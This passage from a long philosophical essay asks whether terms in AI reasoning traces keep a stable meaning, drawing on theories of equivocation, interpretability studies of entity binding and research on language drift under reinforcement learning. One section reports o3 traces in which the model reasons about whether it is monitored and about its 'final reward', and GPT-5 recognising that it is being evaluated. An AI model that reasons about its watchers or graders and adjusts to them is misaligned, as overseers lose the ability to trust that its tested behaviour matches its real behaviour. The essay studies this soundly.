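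Robert Stalnaker instead adds a premise. He imagines a man who sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another and takes them for a single ship. The man thinks "This ship is an aircraft carrier; this ship is British; so there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour." Stalnaker would say that the man tacitly presupposes that this ship is that one, so his reasoning is valid but has a false premise. Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, objects that we can't attribute such premises freely. If someone's incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem turns out to need a conjecture she has never heard of, we shouldn't say that she was presupposing it. It is easy to be too generous in this way when reading traces, because we can repair almost any of them by adding a premise that the model never wrote, such as "what the dog costs now includes its food".

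### Memory or old notes?

Tyler Burge replies that Peter doesn't equivocate, because memory preserves the content of his earlier thought and his later thought refers back to it. In "Pavarotti swam in the lake, and he sang yesterday", "he" has to refer to whoever "Pavarotti" refers to. If Peter's second use of the name works like that "he", both uses must refer to the same person. Peter is mistaken about which singer he saw or heard, so one of his premises is false, but his argument is valid.

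Boghossian finds this implausible because what Peter is thinking about would depend on which premise came to mind first. If he began with his memory of the lake, both uses of "Pavarotti" would refer to the singer on Earth. If he began with yesterday's concert, both would refer to the singer on Twin Earth. This seems odd for a person, who can go through his premises in any order, but less odd for a trace, in which each word depends on the words before it and not on those after it.

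Burge's critics also doubt that memory simply preserves content. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* (2002) reports that David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith see memory as reconstructive, which would make every inference depend partly on evidence that the reconstruction was accurate. The paper sides with Burge but adds that his defenders need to say what mechanism preserves the content.

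A person reading old notes has no such mechanism, and has to work out from the words alone what she meant. If she finds "Rex, 30" in a diary from last year, she may no longer know whether she was recording a bill or a weight. A model that rereads its own trace resembles her in one way, since it can continue from the tokens alone. In normal use, however, later passes also draw directly on the stored activations at "dog" in Mia's first sentence without interpreting the word again, which is much closer to preservative memory.

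If a model's weights are fixed, discarding the activations from earlier steps would change nothing, because the model would compute the same ones again from the tokens. But if a different model continues the trace, or software replaces the early part with a summary to save space, the later passes have only the text and can't reproduce the original activations.

Even if a model preserves what an earlier word was about, a later word may not be about the same thing. On Burge's account, the later use must refer back to the earlier one, and a model may repeat a phrase for other reasons, such as having just written it. When Mia's model writes "So the dog costs 42", it may have perfect access to what "the dog costs" stood for in the first sentence but use the phrase for something else. If the phrase does refer back, the sentence is false, because the amount in the first sentence was 30.

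### Testing Mia's trace for equivocation

We can check whether any constant interpretation saves the trace. Let D be the amount that "the dog costs" stands for and F the price of the food. The three sentences then become:

D = 30
F = 12
So D = 42

The table gives the most natural candidates for D.

| "The dog costs" stands throughout for | "The dog costs 30" | "So the dog costs 42" |
|---|---|---|
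| The price of the animal | True only if the price is 30 | True only if the price is 42 |
| The grooming bill | True | False |
| The total Mia pays | False | True |

No other candidate will do better, because one amount can't be both 30 and 42. The final answer is nevertheless correct.

A defender of the trace might say that the phrase always means the running total, so the amount it refers to can change, as with "the score" during a match. On this reading, the last sentence updates the total in the first by adding 12. Both sentences are true when the model writes them, and "so" is reasonable, but we can't combine them to conclude that a single amount is both 30 and 42.

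The trace that Sullivan and Koller found for their grooming problem does better on this test. If we read "dog" as "grooming" throughout, its figures of $100 before the discount and $70 after it are both right. The model may have conflated two costs, as Sullivan and Koller think, but the trace is also compatible with its having consistently used the wrong word for grooming.

Mia's trace fails the test harmlessly, because it gets 42 by adding two numbers and no step relies on the two uses of "the dog costs" being about the same amount. Suppose the groomer takes 10 percent off the grooming bill and the question is how much Mia saves. The model might continue, "The groomer takes 10 percent off what the dog costs. The dog costs 42. So Mia saves 4.20." The right answer is 3 dollars. The model's last step trades on identity, because it treats the amount the groomer discounts as the amount the model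 has just put at 42. Researchers could test whether a model's odd phrase is harmless by adding questions like this one and checking whether its answers go wrong.

### Stable without being determinate

Two occurrences of an expression can be about the same thing even when there is no fact about which thing that is. Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) argues that this was true of Newton's word "mass". Relativity theory distinguishes a body's rest mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. He also held that a body's mass is the same at any speed, which is true only of rest mass. As with "the dog costs", neither reading makes both claims true.

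Field thought that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted each of these quantities, because nothing made either one its real referent. On an admissible interpretation, the word denotes one of the two quantities, and the same one at every occurrence. A sentence is true if true on every admissible interpretation, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. Newton's view that a body with more mass takes more force to accelerate counts as true, because it holds for both quantities. His claim about momentum counts as neither true nor false.

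In the notation for what an expression e stands for at step k, the requirement on each admissible interpretation I is that for any two steps j and k at which e occurs

I(e, j) = I(e, k)

The interpretations can differ from one another, but each must give a phrase the same meaning throughout the trace. Suppose that "the dog costs" could stand for either the grooming bill or the total, and that Mia also spent 5 dollars on a lead last year. A trace contains this argument: "The dog costs more than the food. The food costs more than the lead. So the dog costs more than the lead." The dog costs 30 dollars on the first interpretation and 42 on the second. The premises and the conclusion are true on both, so the argument is sound although the phrase is indeterminate. The phrase is also stable, because each interpretation gives it the same amount in the first sentence as in the last.

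If the interpretation of a phrase changes between sentences, the sentences can each be true and still contradict each other when combined. "The dog costs less than 35" is true of the grooming bill and "the dog costs more than 40" is true of the total, but no amount is both less than 35 and more than 40. Valid reasoning with an indeterminate term therefore requires the same interpretation at every step, even if the term has no definite referent.

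Field's method doesn't make Mia's original trace true. With the same two candidates, "the dog costs 30" is true only if the grooming bill is meant, and "the dog costs 42" only if the total is meant, so each sentence is neither true nor false. Joined by "and", they form a sentence that is false on both interpretations.

The result is similar for Peter's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, François Recanati thinks that neither of Peter's uses of "Pavarotti" refers determinately, because Peter has confused two people. If each admissible interpretation picks one singer for both uses, the argument is valid, but neither premise is true on every interpretation. The encyclopedia objects that this may not address Boghossian's example, which stipulates that the second use refers determinately to Twin Pavarotti.

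### Does a model infer anything?

Whether the sentences of a trace support one another is a separate question from whether the model infers one from another. A proof in a textbook, for example, can be valid even though the book makes no inferences. Readers usually assume that the model does infer one sentence from another, and that the word "so" marks where it did.

Boghossian (2012) holds in *What is inference?* that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this the taking condition. In a deductive argument, it includes taking the repeated concepts to be the same, so a model that met the condition would have to treat the repeated terms in its premises as coordinated. But Boghossian admits that he can't yet say what taking is. As with Peter, the regress seems to prevent it from being a belief.

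On Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's weaker account, a transition between thoughts is an inference if a rule built into the system produces it from the structure of the thoughts, even if the thinker has no view about the rule. A system with such a rule would pass from "F(x)" and "if F(x), then G(x)" to "G(x)" for any x. It would have to recognize the repeated x as the same, but it wouldn't need a belief about this.

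Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that even if language models have thoughts, they probably move between them only by association. To tell whether a transition between thoughts is associative, they look at what can change it. If you eat lutefisk (a Scandinavian fish dish) and then vomit, the smell may make you feel sick for years. Learning that the fish had been poisoned won't help, although eating it many times without getting sick might. If a transition can be changed only by this kind of retraining, or by rewards and penalties, it is probably associative, while an inference should also respond to reasons.

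Gottlieb and colleagues then consider how people change a model's behavior. Further pretraining weakens one continuation by showing the model others, and fine-tuning attaches rewards and penalties to its outputs. Adjusting the randomness of its word choice doesn't act on any particular transition. The remaining method is conversation. If you tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, it may stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas. They argue that this only looks like a response to a reason, because nobody can act on a reason without believing it, a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, and conversation doesn't change the weights.

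This last step of the argument is the weakest, and it matters most for traces, since a model writes a whole trace without any change to its weights. People often reason from things they don't believe. In a proof by contradiction, you suppose that a claim is true in order to show that it isn't, and the supposition guides every later step. When a model writes "Suppose x is 70" and reasons from it, its activations could serve as that supposition even if the model has acquired no new belief. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgments as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and they don't show that a model would have to store a passing judgment in its weights. They also grant that picking up a rule from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association.

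Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to talk of reasoning on other grounds. Training makes a model's predictions match patterns in data, and nothing in this guarantees that the model will respect logic. The same is true of people, who often don't, so a missing guarantee can't show that a model never infers. But Højer also proposes a measurement that could help here. Take a text x and a change t that preserves its logic, and compare the model's predictions before and after:

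distance( predictions after x, predictions after t(x) ) ≤ ε

where ε is some small number. Renaming a term everywhere it occurs is a change of this kind, but renaming it in one place isn't. If a trace says that Rex needs grooming and that Rex needs food, we could change both names to "Bruno", or only the second. A model that relies on the two occurrences being about the same dog should still conclude that one dog needs both after the first change, and should become much less likely to after the second. This wouldn't show that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion in Boghossian's sense, but it would be evidence that its "so" depends on the identity that the argument needs.

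## Do models keep track of what their terms stand for?

The Rex argument works only if something in the model treats the second "Rex" as being about the same dog as the first. The place to look for this is attention, because it is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. At each position, the model computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. When it processes position i, it compares the query there with the key at every position j up to that point, and mixes in the values according to how well they match. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share that position j gets is

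share(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m), summed over all positions m up to i

where the dot product q_i · k_j measures the match. If only two positions competed, with matches of 5 and 1, the first would get about 98 percent.

Matching one "Rex" with another wouldn't be enough to keep reference fixed, though attention could easily do it because the words are the same. If Mia and her neighbour both have a dog called Rex, a search for the word would find both dogs. It would also miss "he" and "the dog", which may refer to Rex without using his name. So the model needs a mark for the thing itself, separate from the word, and has to attach it both to mentions of the thing and to facts about it. The mark also has to stay the same when those facts change. If a discount takes Rex's grooming bill from 30 dollars to 27, the model should replace the old figure but still treat the bill as the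 same one.

### Marks that tie names to facts

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reports evidence of such marks in LLaMA and Pythia, two model families that are now several generations old. In one of the paper's prompts, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city Bob lives in. The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt connects Thailand with Bob, so that connection must be in the model's activations rather than its weights.

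They proposed that the model gives each pair a binding identifier, an abstract mark that doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair. It adds one vector for the mark to the activations at the person's name and a partner vector to those at the country:

activations at person e in pair k = f(e) + b(k)
activations at country a in pair k = g(a) + c(k)

Here f(e) and g(a) represent the person and the country, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the mark for pair k. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the other half of Bob's mark.

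To test this, Feng and Steinhardt had to change the marks without changing the names. They averaged the activations at the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first. The particular countries roughly cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two marks. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the marks and leave the countries as they were. The table shows how often the largest model they mainly used, with about 30 billion parameters, still answered as the original prompt required. (The scores include a correction for the model's general preference for some answers.)

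| Marks swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the people | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of marks made the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both sets made the marks match again, and the model answered correctly. Replacing the marks with random vectors had almost no effect, so the errors were not simply the result of disturbing the model.

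Feng and Steinhardt also found that marks from one task worked in others, and that the model confused marks more easily when their vectors were close together. But the mechanism isn't universal. The model solved one question-answering task by a more direct kind of binding.

### Looking back for an answer

A mark is useful only if the model can find it later. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how this happens in short stories about two people. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to answer what Carla believes her container holds. According to Prakash and colleagues, it gets to "coffee" in roughly this way:

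1. As it reads the story, it marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and her container to the position of "coffee". There they serve as an address, stored alongside the mark for "second drink".
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the marks for Carla and her container to the last position before the answer. There they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings back "second drink".
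4. "Second drink" then serves as a pointer in its turn. Attention matches it with the position of "coffee" and brings back the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback and the retrieved information the payload. In the attention mechanism, the pointer supplies the query, the address supplies the key, and the value carries the payload. They suggest that models learn to do this because the story comes before the question, so storing each fact under an address is more practical than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

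One experiment distinguishes the pointer from the word it retrieves. It uses a second story with the people in the opposite order and different drinks, so that the right answer is "tea" and tea is the first drink mentioned. The activations from the last position in this story are then put into the original story. If they already hold the word, the model should answer "tea". If they hold only a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but isn't the right answer to either story.

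In Llama-3-70B, activations taken from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and those from beyond layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. So the model first has a pointer to the drink and then retrieves the word. If the model had simply linked Carla's name with coffee, the "beer" answers would be hard to explain.

The model had answered correctly on all 80 stories, so the experiment shows how tracking works when it succeeds but doesn't measure how often it fails. The stories were also very short. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks, and found that retrieval by position works well for things introduced near the beginning or end of the context but is unreliable for those in the middle. Other mechanisms that give a sharper signal make up for this. In a trace thousands of tokens long, nearly every term comes up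 in the middle, so the model must depend heavily on these other mechanisms.

### Changing a number in a trace

In these experiments, the model retrieved facts from text that a person had written. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, studied text the model had written itself. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply numbers by writing out the working one digit at a time. For each digit, the trace gives the product, the digit to write down and the amount to carry. They then changed one number in the trace, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue from there.

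In one trace, a model multiplies 8493 by 7. It computes 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. It then computes 9 × 7 = 63, adds the carry to get 65, and eventually reaches the correct product, 59451. When Zhu and colleagues changed the carry from 2 to 4, the model wrote 59471. This is the product that a carry of 4 should give, since the second sum becomes 67 and the tens digit changes from 5 to 7.

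Of 9,999 such changes to multiplication traces, 7,383 (74 percent) led to exactly the result that the changed number required. In another 767 cases, the model made an error adding the partial products. It may still have used the changed number in those cases, so 74 percent could underestimate how often it did so. The model succeeded more often on a second task, finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers.

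Shortcuts were the largest group of failures, with 1,291 cases. In one trace, where the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model changed the next digit to match but still gave the product as 7967000, which contradicts the digits in its working. When multiplying by 1, it seems to copy the number from the question instead of using those digits.

Zhu and colleagues compare the numbers in a trace to variables in a computer program, which store a value until a later line uses it. The comparison fits most of their results, but the model did about as well or slightly better when they trained it on traces without words such as "digit" and "carry", which serve as the variables' names. The layout was always the same, so the model could presumably identify each number by its position. Ordinary prose has no fixed layout, and a phrase such as "the dog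 costs" may be the only clue to which number a later step should use.

The comparison also fits Goldstein and Levinstein's point that structure doesn't determine reference. A program that stores 42 under the name `dog` and adds 5 gets 47 whether the number stands for a dog's price or a person's age.

### Following a definition

The safest way to give words in a trace a new meaning is to state it. Mia's model could write, "In what follows, 'the dog' means everything Mia pays for." We would then want to know whether the model keeps to this definition or returns to the ordinary meaning of "the dog".

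Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested something close to this with 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra, the best current model, followed the new meaning in 99.8 percent of them, GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in only 63.0 percent. Without the definition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98 percent of the time, so the definition was clearly what led them to use the new one.

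Small failure rates matter more in a long trace. If a model had the same, independent chance of slipping each time it used a redefined word, it would get through ten uses without a slip 98 percent of the time at GPT-6-astra's rate, 60 percent at GPT-5.6-terra's and 1 percent at DeepSeek's. The uses in a real trace surely aren't independent, because a model can imitate its own earlier uses, whether they were right or wrong. We therefore can't work out from the single-question rates how long a definition would last.

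Traces also use words oddly without defining them, as Mia's does. The rest of Wu and Xiao's study withholds the definition of a term, so it is relevant to how another model would read such a trace. In one contract, for example, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, but another clause uses the word with nothing to indicate this. Given only that clause, a model answers that a distributor must report the misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list. Given the definition as well, it answers correctly.

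In a more controlled test, Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash (an earlier version than the one above) got 44 percent of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25 percent for invented words and 15 percent for words with their usual meaning. GPT-6-astra made fewer errors but showed the same pattern, at 37, 13 and 4 percent. Unlike an invented word, a redefined common word gives the reader no sign that its meaning is unfamiliar.

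Many of these mistakes are consistent. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 made-up questions wrong at first. Wu and Xiao asked each question ten more times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of the 229. Taking a majority vote still left 142 errors. For redefined common words, neither the model's stated confidence nor the agreement between its answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. A model can therefore interpret a word consistently and still be wrong about what the writer meant by it.

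Asking the model to explain the word first raised accuracy only from 70 to 71 percent, while giving it the real definition raised accuracy to 97 percent. If we gave Mia's trace to a second model and asked what "the dog costs" meant, it would probably give the ordinary meaning every time we asked.

Models wrote most of these questions and the answer key, and some of its answers are doubtful. Two other models both agreed with the key on 18 of 20 made-up questions but on only 13 of 20 questions about contracts. The contract results were also less clear, because the definitions corrected 163 of 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones.

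### Internal states that correspond to words

The marks in these experiments tell the model which things go together, but not what those things are. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied internal states that do correspond to particular words. They used a refinement of the logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues had used to find numbers behind rows of dots. The new method, the Jacobian lens, first works out how a small change in the activations at one layer would, on average, affect the final layer:

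J = average of (change in final activations at position t′) / (change in activations at position t)

The average covers a thousand texts and every t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words that the model might write much later. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into words gives a list of words that the activation generally disposes the model to say, even if the model isn't about to say them.

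Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this, such swaps changed the answer as intended 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

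One swap can also affect the answers to many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. Over a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, however, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

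These states meet Millière and Buckner's two conditions for representing something, because they carry information about spiders and the model uses that information to count legs. This is better evidence of content than a binding mark, and it connects an internal state with an ordinary English word.

The connection may still fail when the model writes. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The state that the lens labels "Spanish" therefore controls the model's answers and inferences about the language, but not its routine use of the language. If the model produces a phrase such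 as "the dog costs" in a similarly routine way, it could do so without using its "dog" state.

Writing out the steps also seems to make the model less dependent on these states. Removing the strongest of them hurt its performance on GSM8K word problems much less when it wrote a chain of thought than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. It can't hold much internally anyway. When it read a list of unrelated words, the lens found only about six of the earlier words at any point. If a trace introduces a term and then doesn't use it for fifty lines, the model is probably no longer holding it and would have to retrieve it from the earlier text, perhaps by a lookback.

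The lens's main limitation for our purposes is that it lists words without showing how they fit together. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what belongs to what. At the end of Mia's trace, the lens might produce "dog", "grooming", "food", "total" and "42". This would show that the model had the relevant concepts available, but not which of them the 42 goes with.

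### From the prompt to the trace

Evidence that a model tracks things in a prompt gives some reason to expect it to do the same in its own trace, because the same network processes both and attention works the same way. But in a prompt, someone else has chosen the words, usually with care, and the model only has to work out which details belong to which thing. In a trace, it also has to choose a phrase for whatever it has retrieved. It could retrieve the right amount and then call it "the dog". This would be a failure of labelling rather than tracking, and none of the binding or lookback experiments would detect it.

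We could combine these methods to look for tracking directly in a trace. Suppose the model has written, "The dog costs 30. The food costs 12. The groomer takes 10 percent off what the dog costs, so Mia saves". It should continue with 3 dollars, but we could first swap the binding marks on the 30 and the 12 without changing the numbers. If the model then wrote 1.20, we would know that "what the dog costs" gets its amount through the mark it shares with the first sentence. If it still wrote 3, it might have taken the price of grooming straight from the question, so we would need to swap the marks there as well.

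We could run the same test after the model had written "So the dog costs 42". If the next use of "the dog costs" led to a saving of 4.20, the phrase would now be retrieving the total. If it led to a saving of 3, the phrase would be retrieving the grooming bill. The words of the trace alone did not give us this kind of evidence.

But a shared mark doesn't show what the phrase refers to. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped both sets of marks, the answers stayed the same, so a mark has no meaning apart from what it matches. If "the dog costs" has the same mark at two steps, both uses could be about the price of the animal, or both could be about the grooming bill. The matching models on Earth and Twin Earth would also have the same marks for "water".

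The marks could provide coordination, the relation that Fine thinks holds between two occurrences regardless of what they refer to. In Field's terms, they would limit which interpretations are admissible. If the first and last uses of "the dog costs" shared a mark, we would have to give them the same referent, and Mia's trace would contain a contradiction. If they had different marks, we could treat them as two terms with the same spelling, like the names of the two dogs called Rex, and both sentences could be true.

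## Does training change what the words in a trace mean?

Binding marks could show whether two uses of a phrase within one trace are linked. Training changes the model over a longer period, from one version to the next, and a word that the model first used much as people do may serve a different function by the end of training.

### Strange words

The best-known oddity is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese. It is also the least puzzling, because bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence too. For this reason, Sullivan and Koller doubt that it really departs from human language. Mixing languages doesn't change what the words refer to either. If Mia's model wrote the Chinese word for "dog" instead of the English one, the sentence would still be about a dog.

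OpenAI's o3 uses words in stranger ways. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 OpenAI post, quotes traces that the model wrote late in one part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one, the model discusses whether anyone is monitoring it and writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation". "Vantage" seems to mean something like "view", so we can guess what the sentence means. Another trace contains the phrase "the final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)", and it is hard to tell what the words in brackets add.

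Researchers can find words like "illusions", "disclaim" and "overshadows" by looking for extreme differences between how often a word occurs in traces and how often it occurs on the web. OpenAI says that such words sometimes appear where the reasoning has degenerated. But people had to read many traces to notice "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario in the prompt, such as whatever would grade or monitor the model.

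A change in what a phrase refers to is not by itself a change in its meaning. "The manager" refers to a different person in every shop but means the same thing in each. Similarly, if a model writes more about its graders, "the watchers" will refer to them more often even if its meaning hasn't changed. Anyone counting these uses also has to decide what each one refers to, and can do this only by reading the surrounding words in their ordinary sense.

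"Redwood" is a better candidate, because it is a name. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI suggests that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five evaluations that OpenAI's post examines, the word occurs more often than "OpenAI". So "this is a Redwood test" could be a false claim about one organization or a true claim that the test is about safety, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone.

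### Drift as a distance

Sullivan and Koller propose a way to measure language drift. They imagine a probability distribution over everything people might write in response to a question, including both the trace and the answer, and ask how far the model's distribution is from it:

drift = average over questions x of D( what people write given x ‖ what the model writes given x )

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again. For each response, D takes the logarithm of how many times likelier people are to write that response than the model is, then averages these logarithms over the responses that people would write. Nobody can calculate D, because nobody has the full distribution of human language. Sullivan and Koller use it in their proofs but measure something else in their experiments.

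Because the average covers what *people* would write, drift is large when the model neglects something that people often write. Suppose people solve Mia's problem in two ways, equally often: "The grooming costs 30. The food costs 12. So Mia pays 42" and "Mia pays 30 plus 12, which is 42". A model that writes the first 99 percent of the time and the second 1 percent of the time has a drift of

½ × ln(0.5/0.99) + ½ × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

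Everything the first model writes is clear and true. A second model writes each of the same two options 49 percent of the time and nonsense the other 2 percent. Its drift is ln(0.5/0.49), or about 0.02. By this measure, the first model has drifted eighty times as far, even though it never writes nonsense.

### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets no limit on drift. They count any sequence of models in which the average reward never falls as a training run. Their proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be right. They mix this model with the starting model, and its share of the mixture grows from a half to two thirds, three quarters and so on. The reward never falls, because the hypothetical model's answers are the best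 available. But the probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero, so the drift grows without limit.

The proof also holds if the imagined model always writes the clearest possible trace, because drift becomes infinite when the model stops writing the alternatives.

The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning does set a limit. Here a training run is any sequence of models whose fit to a set of example traces never gets worse, so no model can make the examples too improbable. The limit depends on the starting model and the examples, and it could be high if the examples use strange language.

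According to the third theorem, relaxing a limit on drift always raises the maximum reward. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be right, whereas people occasionally give a wrong one. The model therefore gives zero probability to something that people sometimes write, which makes its drift infinite. Sullivan and Koller conclude that we can't restrain drift without giving up some performance.

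This last result doesn't show that a model's wording has to change. Suppose people get Mia's problem wrong 1 percent of the time and a model gets it wrong once in a million attempts. If the model words its right and wrong answers just as people do, its drift is only about 0.08. It could keep improving forever, with its drift slowly growing, and never write an odd phrase. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can be entirely in the answers, and that they haven't shown how much drift a given gain in reward requires.

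They reply with an example of a problem so hard that people usually get it wrong. They argue that if a model writes the same traces as people but gives the right answers, the interpretation of the traces must have changed. But the model may be ignoring its traces, which would make them unfaithful without giving them a new meaning. Or it may write a correct solution that hardly anyone would have thought of, in words that everyone understands. That would count as a great deal of drift, but we would hope for such solutions from a model that is better at mathematics than we are.

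DeepSeek's reward for consistent language made R1's traces more readable but lowered its performance. This result seems consistent with the third theorem, but it shows the effect of only one constraint, and the theorem would be true even if performance had not dropped.

### Thirty training runs

Sullivan and Koller accept that permitting drift isn't the same as causing it. They even cite a finding that reinforcement learning tends to produce solutions close to the model it started from. They hypothesise that drift comes with new tasks. Training on a problem the model can already solve only has to make it succeed more reliably, but training on one it can't solve has to produce new behaviour, and the wording may change too because nothing requires it to stay the same.

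To test this, they trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, each with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the GSM8K word problems. Because the models were weak, this easy set of problems could stand in for a hard one. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning, for 30 runs in total. Before training, the models also tended to answer a question and then invent further questions and answers, so a program that checked only the last answer would often mark them wrong. Qwen's first or last answer was right 61 percent of the time before any training, so much of what it had to learn was to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems.

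Since they couldn't measure drift directly, Sullivan and Koller measured legibility. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90 percent of the way through, and had three other small models guess the answer given by the model that wrote the trace. They didn't give these readers the question, and they counted a guess as correct if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

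The legibility figures in the table summarize the difference between RLVR and supervised fine-tuning over all ten points. A negative figure means that readers did worse with the RLVR traces.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
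| Legibility to other runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The results fit the hypothesis. RLVR made the traces of Llama and Gemma harder to follow, but made almost no difference to Qwen's. Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR runs were also worse at following each other's traces than models from different supervised fine-tuning runs. Sullivan and Koller take this to show that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction.

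But only one model had little new to learn, so we can't tell whether that is why Qwen didn't drift or whether something else about Qwen explains it. The second test changes the readers as well as the writers. If RLVR made a Llama model worse at guessing where a trace was heading, mutual legibility would fall even if all five runs produced traces written in the same way. Having the fine-tuned models read the RLVR traces, and the RLVR models read the fine-tuned models' traces, would separate these effects. The readers in the first test had no more than about a billion parameters, so a phrase that confuses them may be clear to a person or a larger model.

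### What made the traces harder to follow?

In one GSM8K problem, Billy has eight customers. The first three buy one DVD each, the next two buy two each, and the last three buy none. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's trace starts with the three DVDs the first group bought and then the four the second group bought. After RLVR, it starts with the total of eight customers and the fact that three of them bought one DVD each. A reader who sees half of each trace learns less of the working from the second and will make a worse guess at the answer, although its opening sentences are plain English and every word has its usual meaning.

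Later in the same trace, the wording does go wrong. The model writes that the number of customers who bought two DVDs each is 2, and then that "the total number of customers who bought 2 DVDs" is 2 × 2 = 4. Four is the number of DVDs those customers bought. Perhaps RLVR has taught the model to use "total number of customers" for the number of things the customers bought. Both sentences would then be true, and the word "total" would show that the second one counts DVDs.

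Another of Llama's RLVR traces makes this less likely. It gives "the total number of sheep in Charleston, Toulouse, and Seattle" as 80 + 160 = 240, before it has added Seattle's 20. Here "total" seems to refer to a running total, as "the dog costs" may in Mia's trace. A third trace works out "2 fewer" than 25 as "2 − 25 = 23", which is false as arithmetic but follows the order of the English words. We would need to see the same phrase in many traces from the same run to tell whether any of these is a regular new use. Sullivan and Koller print only a few traces, and their legibility scores don't distinguish a phrase with a new referent from a careless phrase, or from a sentence that could have come earlier.

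Style can also change without changing what the words refer to. Sullivan and Koller mention an online tool that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. It turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." The first version is harder to read, but both refer to the same owners and the same permission.

### The right object under the wrong name

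We can only guess what the model meant in the case of Mia's dog, but we have more evidence when a model also points to an object. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that look at a first-person photograph and find an object that would meet a request. Asked for something to hold soapy water, for example, a model might choose a bucket. It writes a trace, then draws a box around the object and labels it. The usual reward depends on how well the box overlaps the correct one and whether the response has the right format, so the model can earn full reward even if it calls the object something else.

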